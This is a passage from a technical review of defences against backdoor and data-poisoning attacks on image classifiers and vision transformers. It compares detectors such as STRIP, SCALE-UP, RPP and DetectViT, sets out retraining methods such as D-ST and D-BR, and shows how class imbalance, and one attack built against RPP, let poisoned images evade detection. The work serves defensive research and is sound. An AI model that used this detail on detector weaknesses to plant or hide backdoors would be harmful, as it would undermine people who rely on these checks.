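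Guo and colleagues chose the target classes at random, which may partly explain why the average gain on CIFAR-10 was so small. The AUROC rose from 0.816 to 0.830 for TUAP and from 0.918 to 0.925 for WaNet, and stayed the same for BadNets and ISSBA. The largest gain with brightening was for ISSBA on Tiny ImageNet with VGG-19, from 0.767 to 0.836. With noise instead of brightening on CIFAR-10, the correction raised the AUROC for the label-consistent attack from 0.816 to 0.873 but lowered it for WaNet from 0.497 to 0.432.

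The correction also needs a lot of clean data. At 100 images per class, it needs 1,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 20,000 for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The 20,000 images are equal to a fifth of the size of Tiny ImageNet's training set.

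## From scores to a decision about each image

After running several altered copies of an image through the preliminary model, the defender has a list of probabilities for each copy and must combine these lists into one number to rank the image by. The defender must then choose a cutoff in the ranking and decide what to do with the images on either side of it.

### Scoring the same copies in different ways

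Suppose the preliminary model gives the marked frog a probability of 0.98 for "aeroplane", and five randomly rotated copies of it get 0.98, 0.97, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.99. An unmarked frog gets a probability of 0.90 for "frog", and its copies get 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.88 and 0.82. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that the remaining probability always goes to one other class.

| Score | Frog with the grid | Frog without the grid |
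|---|---|---|
| Share of copies whose label changes | 0.40 | 0 |
| Average entropy of the copies | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| Variance of the class probability | 0.197 | 0.0014 |
| Average of the largest probability change | 0.37 | 0.05 |

SCALE-UP and MSPC count labels, STRIP uses entropy, TRACE uses variance, and RPP uses the largest probability change. Chen and colleagues' test uses a feature distance, which requires the network's features and can't be computed from the predicted probabilities alone.

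By three of the four scores, the model's predictions change more for the frog with the grid than for the other frog. But the frog with the grid has lower entropy, because the model is confident about every copy, including the two it classifies as a frog. STRIP flags images with low entropy, so it could flag this one even though the trigger failed on two copies. A defender who replaces entropy with variance therefore can't assume that poisoned images will stay at the same end of the ranking.

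Counting labels works even if the model doesn't return probabilities, but it produces many ties. SCALE-UP makes five copies, so its basic score has only six possible values. If a tenth of the clean images keep their label in all five copies, about 5,000 clean images tie with the most suspicious poisoned images, and no threshold can separate the two.

Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, measured this problem in a different kind of test, using FLIP, an attack that plants a backdoor by changing only the labels. For each image, one of their checks finds the 20 images with the most similar features and counts how many have a different label. In one attack on CIFAR-10, 396 images tied at the highest value. A defender who could delete only 200 images would in effect be choosing among them by their order in the file.

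### Spread among the copies and distance from the original

Variance measures how much the copies differ from one another. The share of changed labels, the largest probability change and the feature distance all compare each copy with the untransformed image.

Let a be the probability of the target class when the trigger works and b its probability when the trigger fails. If the trigger survives with probability q, the variance among many copies is about

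q(1 − q)(a − b)².

In the example, the trigger survived in three copies of five, a averages 0.98 and b averages 0.075. The formula gives 0.24 × 0.819, or 0.197, as in the table. For a dirty-label image with a close to 1 and b close to 0, the spread is about q(1 − q), while the average distance from the original is about 1 − q:

| Trigger survival rate q | Spread among the copies | Distance from the original |
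|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

A trigger that fails in every transformed copy produces no more spread in the predictions than one that survives in every copy. If every rotation disables the grid, the model classifies all five copies as a frog, and the variance can be lower than for an unmarked frog, while the distance is at its largest. A left-right flip makes all the copies identical, so the spread is zero for every image, even if the flip disables the trigger.

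Spread can also mislead a test that flags steady predictions. If strong brightening turns every copy of a clean frog image almost white, the model may give all the copies the same wrong label. The spread is then low, which makes the clean image look suspicious, but the distance is large because the prediction has changed. Distance is therefore the safer choice in both kinds of test. Entropy has a similar weakness to spread, because Gao and colleagues' formula leaves out the prediction for the unblended picture.

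Some tests have no original to compare with. When TRACE pastes a stop sign into many places in a picture, the untouched picture doesn't contain that sign, so only the spread is available.

### How many copies to make

If a transformation changes an image's prediction with probability r, the share of changed labels among J copies has a standard error of

√( r(1 − r) / J ).

At a true rate of one half, the standard error is 0.22 with 5 copies and 0.05 with 100. Halving the error takes four times as many copies.

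Whether an error of 0.22 matters depends on how far apart the poisoned and clean images are. Take the training set of 50,000 images with 500 poisoned, and a gentle transformation that changes 90% of poisoned predictions and 5% of clean ones. If the defender flags every image whose label changes in more than half of its copies, the expected results are:

| Copies per image | Poisoned images flagged | Clean images flagged | Precision |
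|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 | 2,475 | 15% |
| 3 | 486 | 359 | 58% |
| 5 | 496 | 57 | 90% |

This is the best case, because it assumes that every clean image has the same 5% chance of changing. If 5% of the clean images always change and the rest never do, all 2,475 false alarms remain no matter how many copies the defender makes. More copies reduce the effect of an unlucky rotation, but they don't help with an image that any rotation makes hard to recognise.

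Gao and colleagues mostly used 100 copies of each image, but found that about 10 were enough for one trigger on GTSRB, because every image with the trigger then had lower entropy than every clean image. A defender who has no images with the trigger can't check for this separation. Gao and colleagues suggest adding copies until the standard deviation of the clean images' entropies stops changing much. With 10 copies, the test took about 6.1 milliseconds per image. Testing 50,000 training images would therefore take about five minutes, or about 50 minutes with 100 copies if the time grows in proportion to the number of copies.

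With only three copies, as in RPP, scores can be coarse, because each copy in which noise disables the trigger adds about a third to the score. At the noise level that Lin and colleagues mostly used, the BadNets trigger survived 77.4% of the time on balanced CIFAR-10. If failures are independent, about 13% of poisoned images lose the trigger in at least two of the three copies, and a threshold just below two thirds would miss them. Raising the threshold to just above two thirds would reduce the misses to the 1.2% that lose the trigger in all three.

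RPP caught 98.5% of the poisoned images in this setting. Either the threshold was above two thirds, or the poisoned images under inspection withstood noise better than the images used to measure the survival rate. The second explanation is plausible if the network had memorised the labels of its training images.

### Where to cut the ranking

The simplest threshold is a fixed value. SCALE-UP leaves the defender to choose this value, which Pal and colleagues consider a drawback.

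Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by flagging a fixed share of the images, the top 5%. That is 2,500 images out of 50,000, whatever the amount of poison. Even a perfect ranking then has limits:

| Poisoned images among 50,000 | Highest possible precision | Highest possible true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | – |
| 150 | 6% | 100% |
| 500 | 20% | 100% |
| 2,500 | 100% | 100% |
| 4,500 | 100% | 56% |

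Both figures can reach 100% only if the chosen share equals the poisoning rate, which the defender doesn't know.

A conformal threshold, such as RPP's, is instead set to target a chosen false-positive rate. The number of flagged images can then grow with the amount of poison, but precision still depends on how rare the poison is. Lin and colleagues report a true-positive rate of 96.7% and a false-positive rate of 3.2% against BadNets on CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 2. If the same rates held in a set of 50,000 images with 500 poisoned, the test would flag about 484 poisoned images and 1,584 clean ones, a precision of 23%. With 150 poisoned images, precision would be 8%. When 1% of the images are poisoned, the false-positive rate has to be below about 1% for at least half the flagged images to be poisoned.

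Counting the flagged images does not show whether any training images are poisoned. With 100 calibration images, the number of false alarms among 50,000 clean images has a standard deviation of more than 1,100, so an extra 484 flagged images would be within the normal variation.

Deleting the highest-scoring images from each class separately can help when scores aren't comparable between classes. Dey and Islam show this with SPECTRE, an older detector that models the features of each class separately. They flipped 1,500 labels, and 1,499 of the altered images ended up in one class. When they deleted the 2,728 highest-scoring images overall, 2,372 of them were outside that class, and only 23.3% of the poison was removed. Deleting the same number from within the class removed 80.5%. But a real defender doesn't know which class holds the poison and has to delete images from every class.

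If a defender can work out the target class, testing only the images with that label greatly improves precision. Suppose an attacker has relabelled 150 images as aeroplanes, and RPP still flags 96.7% of poisoned images and 3.2% of clean ones within that class. Testing only the images labelled "aeroplane" would flag 145 poisoned images and 160 clean ones, raising precision from 8% to 48%.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, use a search for suspicious classes in a detector that doesn't transform images:

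1. Approximate each image's features by a weighted average of the features of clean images with the same label, and subtract the result.
2. In each class, estimate whether a group of images has remainders that are shifted in the same direction, and how strong the shift is.
3. Keep only the classes whose shift is far stronger than the typical class's.
4. Within those classes, flag the images whose remainders lie furthest in the direction of the shift.

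The threshold in the last step comes from m clean images of the class, whose scores have mean s̄ and standard deviation σ̂:

τ = s̄ + t · σ̂ · √(1 + 1/m).

Here t is a value from Student's t-distribution, which allows for the uncertainty of a small sample. With 30 clean images and a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is about 2.5 standard deviations above the clean mean. SCR deletes nothing from classes it doesn't flag, so it can leave a clean dataset intact, unlike a fixed 5% cut. But Yang and colleagues assume a single target class. An all-to-all attack spreads the poison over every class, so there may be no class that stands out.

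### Dropping the suspects and retraining

The most direct use of the flagged images is to delete them and train a new network on the rest. Yang and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Averaged over the attacks on each dataset, SCR flagged more than 99.5% of the poisoned images and less than 2% of the clean ones. After retraining, the average attack success rate was below 1%, and accuracy on clean images was within 0.3 percentage points of the accuracy after removing exactly the poisoned images.

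False alarms therefore did little harm in these experiments. Discarding 1,584 clean images, as in the RPP calculation, would remove only 3.2% of the clean data. False alarms could do much more harm if they fell mainly on rare types, such as seaplanes, or on a class with only 25 images.

Dey and Islam argue that the retrained network's performance is a better measure of a defence than its detection score. The FLIP attack, which flipped 3% of the CIFAR-10 labels, made a network classify 99.7% of truck images with the trigger as deer. SPECTRE, set to delete 20% of every class, reduced this to 0.97%, and the retrained network was 90.94% accurate on clean images. A simpler check compared each image with the average features of every class, using a network that had never been trained on these labels. It deleted only 6% of the data, and the retrained network had higher accuracy and a lower attack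 success rate than with SPECTRE.

Choosing a detection method by AUROC would sometimes have led to the wrong choice. Another method, Confident Learning, had a higher AUROC than this check on two of four pairs of classes, but on one of those two, dogs misclassified as cats, the attack success rate after deletion was 2.6 times as high. AUROC measures the whole ranking, whereas deletion removes only the images ranked most suspicious. Dey and Islam also found that beyond some point, removing more of the poison no longer lowered the attack success rate. Some of the remaining success may be ordinary error, since even a network trained on correct labels classified 6.1% of the dogs with a trigger as cats.

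These experiments used one dataset and an attack that doesn't alter training images, so they give no direct evidence about stability tests. But any test that ranks images for deletion could have the same gap between its AUROC and the safety of the final network.

### Retraining with most labels ignored

Chen and colleagues treat only the top 5% of images as suspects, so they can't rely on deleting suspects to remove the poison. When 4,500 images are poisoned, at least 2,000 of them fall outside the suspect group. In their method, D-ST (Distinguishment and Secure Training), they therefore trust the labels of only the steadiest 20%.

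D-ST first trains the part of the network that computes features. It makes two altered versions of each image and trains the network to give them similar features. For the 10,000 trusted images, it also trains the network to give similar features to images with the same label. It ignores the labels of the other 40,000. Images of a frog, a ship and a lorry that share a grid and the false label "aeroplane" are therefore much less likely to form a cluster.

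Next, D-ST trains the last layer, which turns features into classes, by minimising

L = −(1/N_c) Σ log p_y(x) + (λ/N_p) Σ log p_y(x),

where p_y(x) is the probability that the network gives to the label y of the image x. The first sum covers the N_c trusted images and rewards the network for predicting their labels. The second covers the N_p suspects and penalises it for predicting theirs. The weight λ is only 0.001, because larger values tended to reduce accuracy. The undecided images play no part in this step.

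Chen and colleagues compared D-ST with two simpler procedures, averaging over seven attacks on CIFAR-10:

| Labels used to learn the features | Labels used for the last layer | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 84.65% | 45.75% |
| All | All | 93.43% | 93.73% |
| Trusted only (D-ST) | Trusted, with a penalty on the suspects' labels | 91.66% | 1.21% |

D-ST keeps most of the accuracy that labels provide while avoiding the backdoor that training on all of them creates. On CIFAR-100, its average attack success rate was 0.05% and its clean accuracy was 67.79%, compared with 71.12% when all the labels were used. On CIFAR-10, its highest attack success rate was 6.40%, for the label-consistent attack.

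In another experiment, Chen and colleagues used all the labels to learn the features but kept D-ST's method for the last layer. Against the dirty-label attacks, the attack success rate stayed below 1%, and accuracy was usually higher than with D-ST. Against the two clean-label attacks, the attack success rate was 99.77% for SIG and 98.34% for the label-consistent attack. Ignoring doubtful labels while learning the features was therefore essential against clean-label poison but made little difference to the dirty-label attacks.

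### Unlearning the suspects and relearning the trusted images

D-BR (Distinguishment and Backdoor Removal) repairs a network that already has a backdoor. It starts with a network trained normally on all the data and alternates between two steps:

1. Make one pass through the suspects, changing the network so that it gives their labels a lower probability.
2. Make one pass through the trusted images, training the network to predict their labels as usual.

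Chen and colleagues repeated the two steps, unlearning and relearning, for 20 rounds. Unlearning alone reduced the attack success rate, but accuracy on clean images kept falling. It has no stopping point, because a probability can always move closer to zero, which lowers the loss further. Relearning alone preserved accuracy but hardly weakened the backdoor. When the steps are combined, the passes through the trusted images keep restoring the accuracy lost to unlearning.

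These are D-BR's average results:

| Dataset | Attacks | Attack success, before and after | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7 | 97.29% → 0.31% | 92.46% → 92.42% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 99.77% → 0.07% | 74.43% → 73.36% |
| ImageNet subset | 4 | 98.19% → 0.02% | 84.95% → 83.03% |

On CIFAR-10, D-BR also worked against both clean-label attacks, leaving an attack success rate of 0.24% for SIG and 0% for the label-consistent attack. At most a fifth of the suspect images in those cases were poisoned.

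### Why both methods tolerate poor precision

In D-ST, if a clean image is among the suspects, the network mainly loses the use of its label. The network still learns from the image itself, and the penalty on the label has a very small weight. In D-BR, the network unlearns clean suspects, but then relearns the same classes from 10,000 trusted images. Hardly any of those carry the trigger, so the network learns to recognize frogs and ships again without regaining the backdoor.

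Both methods therefore depend more on the purity of the trusted group than on that of the suspect group. When Chen and colleagues enlarged the trusted group in D-BR to 80% of the data, poisoned images got into it and the attack success rate rose. With no trusted images, clean accuracy could collapse. Trusted groups of 20% and 40% worked well.

The most extreme case is ResNet-50 with BadNets, where only about 225 of the 2,500 suspects were poisoned, no more than in a random sample. D-BR still reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 0%, while clean accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points. The ranking helped only among the images with the steadiest predictions, where it kept poisoned images out of the trusted group.

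Random suspects sufficed there because 9% of the whole set was poisoned. If only 150 of the 50,000 images were poisoned, a random group of 2,500 would contain seven or eight of them, perhaps too few for the network to unlearn the trigger. The smallest number of poisoned images Chen and colleagues tried was 250, in a test with SIG. D-BR reduced the attack success rate in that test from 93.26% to 0.75%, but clean accuracy fell from 92.00% to 87.9%. At least 90% of the suspects were clean, and unlearning them probably caused the drop of about four points.

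## Comparisons with other detectors on harder data

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in every class, while in a medical collection healthy patients can outnumber cancer cases by more than a thousand to one. Lin and colleagues therefore compared thirteen detectors on imbalanced versions of CIFAR-10, using ten attacks. They kept all 5,000 images in one class and cut the other nine classes equally. At an imbalance ratio of 100, each small class has 50 images and the whole set has 5,450. The attacker relabels images from the small classes as the large class.

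### Thirteen detectors on uneven classes

Five of the thirteen detectors disturb the image and look for steady predictions: SCALE-UP, MSPC, STRIP, RPP and BBCaL, which also makes random changes. TED follows the unaltered image's features through the network's layers and flags images whose path differs from that of clean ones. IBD-PSC alters the network instead of the image. Activation clustering splits the features of each class into two groups and treats the smaller group as poison.

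These are the results for BadNets, with the true-positive rate first and the false-positive rate second:

| Detector | Balanced | Ratio 2 | Ratio 100 | Ratio 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCALE-UP | 100% / 19.3% | 95.8% / 44.0% | 90.7% / 45.3% | 67.3% / 54.1% |
| MSPC | 92.2% / 22.7% | 88.2% / 45.1% | 23.4% / 10.6% | 10.6% / 2.8% |
| STRIP | 98.5% / 10.3% | 90.2% / 18.9% | 49.5% / 22.4% | 18.6% / 20.1% |
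| BBCaL | 98.9% / 10.1% | 95.7% / 18.4% | 67.6% / 29.9% | 41.5% / 33.6% |
| RPP | 98.5% / 5.9% | 96.7% / 3.2% | 100% / 9.2% | 83.3% / 14.3% |
| TED | 100% / 2.9% | 96.2% / 4.8% | 76.9% / 9.3% | 46.7% / 12.6% |
| IBD-PSC | 99.4% / 4.5% | 95.3% / 6.8% | 85.4% / 12.0% | 51.7% / 17.8% |
| Activation clustering | 97.8% / 2.8% | 56.1% / 16.1% | 39.2% / 0.4% | 0% / 0% |

At a ratio of 100, SCALE-UP still finds most of the poisoned images but also flags almost half of the clean ones. MSPC flags few images, poisoned or clean. At a ratio of 200, STRIP flags clean images slightly more often than poisoned ones.

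A badly placed threshold could cause some of this loss. If the scores of poisoned and clean images follow two bell curves of equal width, the rates in the table give a rough estimate of how much the AUROC falls between ratios of 2 and 100: from about 0.91 to 0.85 for SCALE-UP, from 0.82 to 0.64 for MSPC and from 0.94 to 0.70 for STRIP. So the detectors probably also got worse at ranking poisoned images above clean ones, and a better threshold would recover only part of the loss.

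Averaging the published rates over all ten attacks gives a similar picture:

| Detector | Balanced | Ratio 2 | Ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCALE-UP | 79.3% / 21.2% | 74.4% / 33.3% | 53.4% / 28.8% |
| MSPC | 85.6% / 19.0% | 76.7% / 28.2% | 30.9% / 9.8% |
| STRIP | 57.1% / 16.6% | 51.2% / 20.4% | 24.3% / 21.0% |
| BBCaL | 89.0% / 12.4% | 82.9% / 18.6% | 53.7% / 27.3% |
| RPP | 94.9% / 9.1% | 91.2% / 10.8% | 71.3% / 13.2% |
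| TED | 90.9% / 9.9% | 88.0% / 12.3% | 59.9% / 18.5% |
| IBD-PSC | 91.3% / 9.9% | 86.9% / 12.7% | 62.7% / 19.2% |

On balanced data, RPP, TED and IBD-PSC perform similarly, although only RPP disturbs the image. At an imbalance ratio of 100, RPP outperforms the other two but still misses more than a quarter of the poisoned images.

Lin and colleagues, who ran this comparison, also developed RPP, one of the detectors in it. They used the official code where it existed, with the recommended settings, and did not retune the other detectors for uneven classes. They sometimes describe those detectors inaccurately. For example, they call IBD-PSC a test of maximum margins, which it is not. They may still have run the methods correctly. On balanced CIFAR-10 with Blend, they measured 94.8% and 12.4% for MSPC, not far from the 99.9% and 10.4% that its developers reported.

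The probably small number of poisoned images is another reason for caution. Lin and colleagues don't state the poisoning rate for this comparison, but they used 0.3% in several other CIFAR-10 experiments. At that rate and a ratio of 100, there would be about 16 poisoned images, so finding one more would raise the true-positive rate by six percentage points. Averaging over several runs reduces this noise, but small differences between detectors still mean little. RPP's rise from 96.7% to 100% between ratios of 2 and 100 is probably not a real improvement. With 16 poisoned images, RPP would also flag about 500 clean ones, so only 3% of the images it flagged would be poisoned.

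### Attacks that change the order

RPP's detection rate dropped most on ISSBA, from 89.0% of the poisoned images at a ratio of 2 to 52.2% at 100, while its false-positive rate stayed at about 11%. SCALE-UP caught 63.7% at a ratio of 100 but flagged 32.9% of the clean images.

On WaNet, STRIP did worse than guessing even with balanced classes, flagging 13.3% of the poisoned images and 29.9% of the clean ones. Blending therefore left the predictions for poisoned images less certain than those for clean images. Pal and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.896 for the same test and attack, also on training images. A different threshold can't explain the discrepancy, because a detector with an AUROC of 0.896 would normally flag many more poisoned images than clean ones at any threshold.

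RPP caught 95.0% of Sleeper Agent's poisoned images on balanced data, although the attack's training images don't contain the trigger patch. The faint disturbance in these images may make the model's predictions on them steadier. Or Lin and colleagues may have tested images with the patch added, as an attacker would submit them later, but their description doesn't make this clear.

RPP also worked well against two of the attacks that the feature-consistency score had failed to detect. On balanced data, it detected 92.2% of the poisoned images for Adap-patch and 89.0% for Adap-blend, with false-positive rates of 6.0% and 10.4%. Lin and colleagues then designed an attack against RPP in which a fifth of the altered images carry the trigger plus noise and keep their original labels. RPP detected 90.0% of the poisoned images on balanced data but 59.7% at a ratio of 200, where it also flagged 26.4%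 of the clean images.

### Why uneven classes hurt

A network trained on 5,000 images of aeroplanes and 50 of frogs can reach high accuracy by predicting "aeroplane" whenever an image is unclear. It then still predicts "aeroplane" for clean aeroplane images after heavy transformations, which a stability test treats as a sign of poison.

The small model of trigger survival gives an idea of the size of the effect. In the earlier example of a harsh transformation, clean predictions changed 80% of the time and the AUROC was 0.875. Now suppose that 92% of the clean images belong to the large class and change only 10% of the time, while the rest change 90% of the time. The overall rate for clean images drops to 16%, and the AUROC to about 0.56. (These rates of change are invented.)

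RPP's scores fit this account. On SVHN, its threshold was far lower for very imbalanced data than for balanced data, so predictions for many clean images must have become very steady. RPP can partly adapt by moving its threshold, whereas MSPC's is always zero.

Uneven data poses another difficulty for MSPC, which learns its mask from suspected images. Those could be thousands of clean aeroplanes and a handful of poisoned images. If the network predicts "aeroplane" for almost anything, a mask can preserve that prediction without covering the trigger.

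Detectors that compare groups of images perform poorly for another reason. Activation clustering needs enough poisoned images to form a group, and 16 among 5,000 aeroplane images may be too few.

Two further experiments by Lin and colleagues complicate the explanation. In one, they trained the network with logit adjustment, a method that offsets the advantage of large classes. RPP's false-positive rate under BadNets rose from 3.2% to 22.2% at a ratio of 2 and from 9.2% to 26.1% at 100, and fell only at 200, from 14.3% to 10.4%. If bias towards the large class were the whole problem, the correction should have lowered the rate. They didn't try it with the other detectors.

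In the second experiment, the attacker targeted a small class. At a ratio of 200, RPP caught 90.0% of the poisoned images and flagged 6.0% of the clean ones, better than when the target was the large class. But predictions on clean aeroplane images should be equally stable whichever class is targeted, so bias alone doesn't explain the fewer false alarms.

Uneven classes also make the attack easier. On MNIST, with 0.3% of the training set poisoned and a trigger of size 4, the attack success rate was 39.2% on balanced data and 100% at a ratio of 100. The same experiments include some backdoors that the network had only partly learned. On balanced data, increasing the trigger size from 6 to 8 raised the attack success rate from 52.3% to 90.5% and the share of poisoned images that RPP caught from 73.1% to 97.2%. These results suggest that detection depends on how well the preliminary model has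 learned the backdoor, and they are better evidence for this than the earlier CIFAR-10 experiment. However, the larger trigger may also withstand noise better.

### The missing test for changing predictions

All five disturbance tests in the comparison look for steady predictions. Lin and colleagues did not include the feature-consistency score, which looks for large changes. The independent tests of that score, by Pal and colleagues and by Guo, Demontis and colleagues, used CIFAR-10 with classes of equal size, so they don't show how well it works when class sizes are unequal.

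The score could rank clean images of small classes as more suspicious than the poison. A network trained on only 50 frogs may keep predicting "aeroplane" for a poisoned frog even after a rotation spoils the trigger. Its predictions for clean frogs may also be unstable because it was trained on so few.

Wrongly flagging fragile images would also do more harm than wrongly flagging steady ones. RPP's false alarms probably fall mostly on steady images of the large class, which has thousands of images and can lose some. A test that flags fragile images could delete much of a class that has only 50. Chen and colleagues trust the labels of only the steadiest 20%, about 1,090 images at a ratio of 100, so their trusted group could consist almost entirely of aeroplanes. A network retrained on those labels would then have few labelled examples of the other nine classes.

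### Other networks and photographs of wildlife

Lin and colleagues also ran RPP on other networks, again with BadNets on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Balanced | Ratio 200 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 99.9% / 10.1% | 90.0% / 26.9% |
| DenseNet-161 | 94.4% / 18.3% | 88.9% / 30.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 90.3% / 13.7% | 77.8% / 23.8% |

DenseNet-161 is one of the two networks in which the feature-consistency score did not concentrate the poisoned images at the top of its ranking. RPP still found most of them, perhaps because it compares ten class probabilities rather than thousands of features. But its false-positive rate on balanced data was three times as high as with the residual network in the main comparison.

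The hardest data in the paper comes from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs in which some species are naturally much rarer than others. Lin and colleagues picked ten classes at random and trained a vision transformer on them. Across six attacks, RPP caught between 74.8% and 87.1% of the poisoned images and flagged between 10.9% and 24.3% of the clean ones. This is clearly worse than on balanced CIFAR-10, though they call it comparable to the other results. They ran no other detector on these photographs, so we can't tell whether another would have done better.

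### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches. In each layer, several attention heads separately assign a weight to each patch. *DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses these weights to detect triggers without altering the picture. On a clean picture, different heads concentrate on different areas. A conspicuous trigger in one spot makes nearly all of them concentrate there, while a faint trigger pattern over the whole image makes some heads much more concentrated than others. DetectViT flags a picture if either effect is more than three standard deviations above the average for 128 clean pictures, which can come from an unrelated collection.

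Huang and colleagues compared their detector with TeCo, SCALE-UP and PatchProc, which all alter the image. PatchProc alters individual patches and checks whether the label changes. The tests used new images and a model that the attackers had tampered with directly, so they are only indirect evidence about cleaning a training set. Each entry gives the true-positive rate, the false-positive rate and the AUROC.

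| Detector | BadViT | TrojViT | BadCLIP | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCo | 78.0% / 61.9% / 0.63 | 55.0% / 51.8% / 0.51 | 99.2% / 39.5% / 0.89 | 1.84–4.29 |
| SCALE-UP | 88.7% / 30.7% / 0.81 | 85.0% / 42.0% / 0.74 | 91.8% / 65.0% / 0.66 | 0.02–0.07 |
| PatchProc | 90.6% / 18.4% / 0.89 | 87.6% / 21.4% / 0.85 | 87.0% / 26.8% / 0.82 | 0.67–0.83 |
| DetectViT | 100% / 1.6% / 1.00 | 90.8% / 5.9% / 0.95 | 100% / 0.2% / 1.00 | 0.01–0.02 |

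All three attacks use patches that the attacker has optimised for the model. A second set of experiments, on a transformer trained with Tiny ImageNet, included two attacks closer to ordinary data poisoning. SCALE-UP scored 0.88 on the label-consistent attack and 0.95 on the other, which hides its trigger in the low frequencies of the image. The 0.88 is close to the 0.904 that SCALE-UP's developers obtained on Tiny ImageNet with a residual network, so the transformer may not be the reason for SCALE-UP's weaker results in the table.

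TeCo scored only 0.57 and 0.52 on the same two attacks, although its average on Tiny ImageNet with a residual network was 0.969. Its worst result in the original paper also came from a network with transformer layers. In transformers, the different kinds of damage may affect pictures with and without a trigger more similarly. On two attacks against self-supervised encoders, TeCo's AUROC was 0.37 and 0.35, so it tended to rank clean pictures as more suspicious than those with a trigger.

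The detectors differ even more in speed than in accuracy. At its slowest, 4.29 seconds per image, TeCo would need about two and a half days to check 50,000 images on the single graphics card that Huang and colleagues used. SCALE-UP would need between 20 minutes and an hour. Huang and colleagues attribute much of TeCo's time to producing the damaged copies, with blurring among the slow steps. DetectViT adds almost no time to an ordinary prediction.

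The three disturbance tests also need class labels to compare, so they could not run on LLaVA, a model that outputs sentences. On LLaVA, DetectViT caught 96% of the pictures with a trigger and flagged 3% of the clean ones.

This comparison, too, comes from the winning method's own developers. DetectViT's false-positive rate of 0.2% on BadCLIP depends on a favourable choice of pictures, from iNaturalist, for setting the threshold. When the threshold was set with 128 pictures from six other collections, the rate was between 2.7% and 8.5%. DetectViT's large advantage in AUROC doesn't depend on that choice.

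### Ranking training images without disturbing them

*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) ranks training images by their similarity to a few examples that an expert has verified as clean or poisoned. It does not test any disturbance method, but two of its findings are relevant to how to use and judge a stability score.

When calibrated with two verified clean images from each CIFAR-10 class, SAGE wrongly removed about 180 to 220 clean training images. It wrongly removed about 1,500 to 2,200 when the 20 clean examples were drawn at random. A random draw of that size usually misses at least one class, so clean training images from that class have no clean example to resemble.

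This is consistent with the results of Lin and colleagues, who got fewer false alarms when the calibration set was as uneven as the training set. Han and colleagues' training set was balanced, so in both cases the better calibration set matched the data under inspection. But when classes are very uneven, a matched set can miss the small ones. At a ratio of 100, a random set of 100 calibration images would contain, on average, no images from three or four of the nine small classes. Such a set could keep the overall false-positive rate low while giving those classes little protection.

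SAGE and EPIC both reduced the success rate of one attack without a trigger to 5%. SAGE removed 897 images on average, while EPIC, which looks for isolated images during training, removed 20,174, about 40% of the training set. Attack success after cleaning is therefore a poor measure of a ranking unless the number of deleted images is reported with it.

Dey and Islam tested how the ranking changed when they kept their nearest-neighbour check and replaced only the network that supplied the features. The attack had relabelled images, mostly dogs as cats. Features from a network trained on the false labels gave an AUROC of 0.546. Features from DINOv2, a public network that had never seen these labels, gave 0.967. A network of the same type as the first, trained on the correct labels, gave 0.995, so the false labels had caused the first network's failure.

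A defender who relies on a stability score can't use DINOv2 in the same way, because a network trained without the poisoned labels should not respond to the trigger. The defender could run both checks on the same dataset, using independent features to look for false labels and a preliminary model trained on the poisoned data to look for triggers, but neither Dey and Islam nor Han and colleagues tested this combination.
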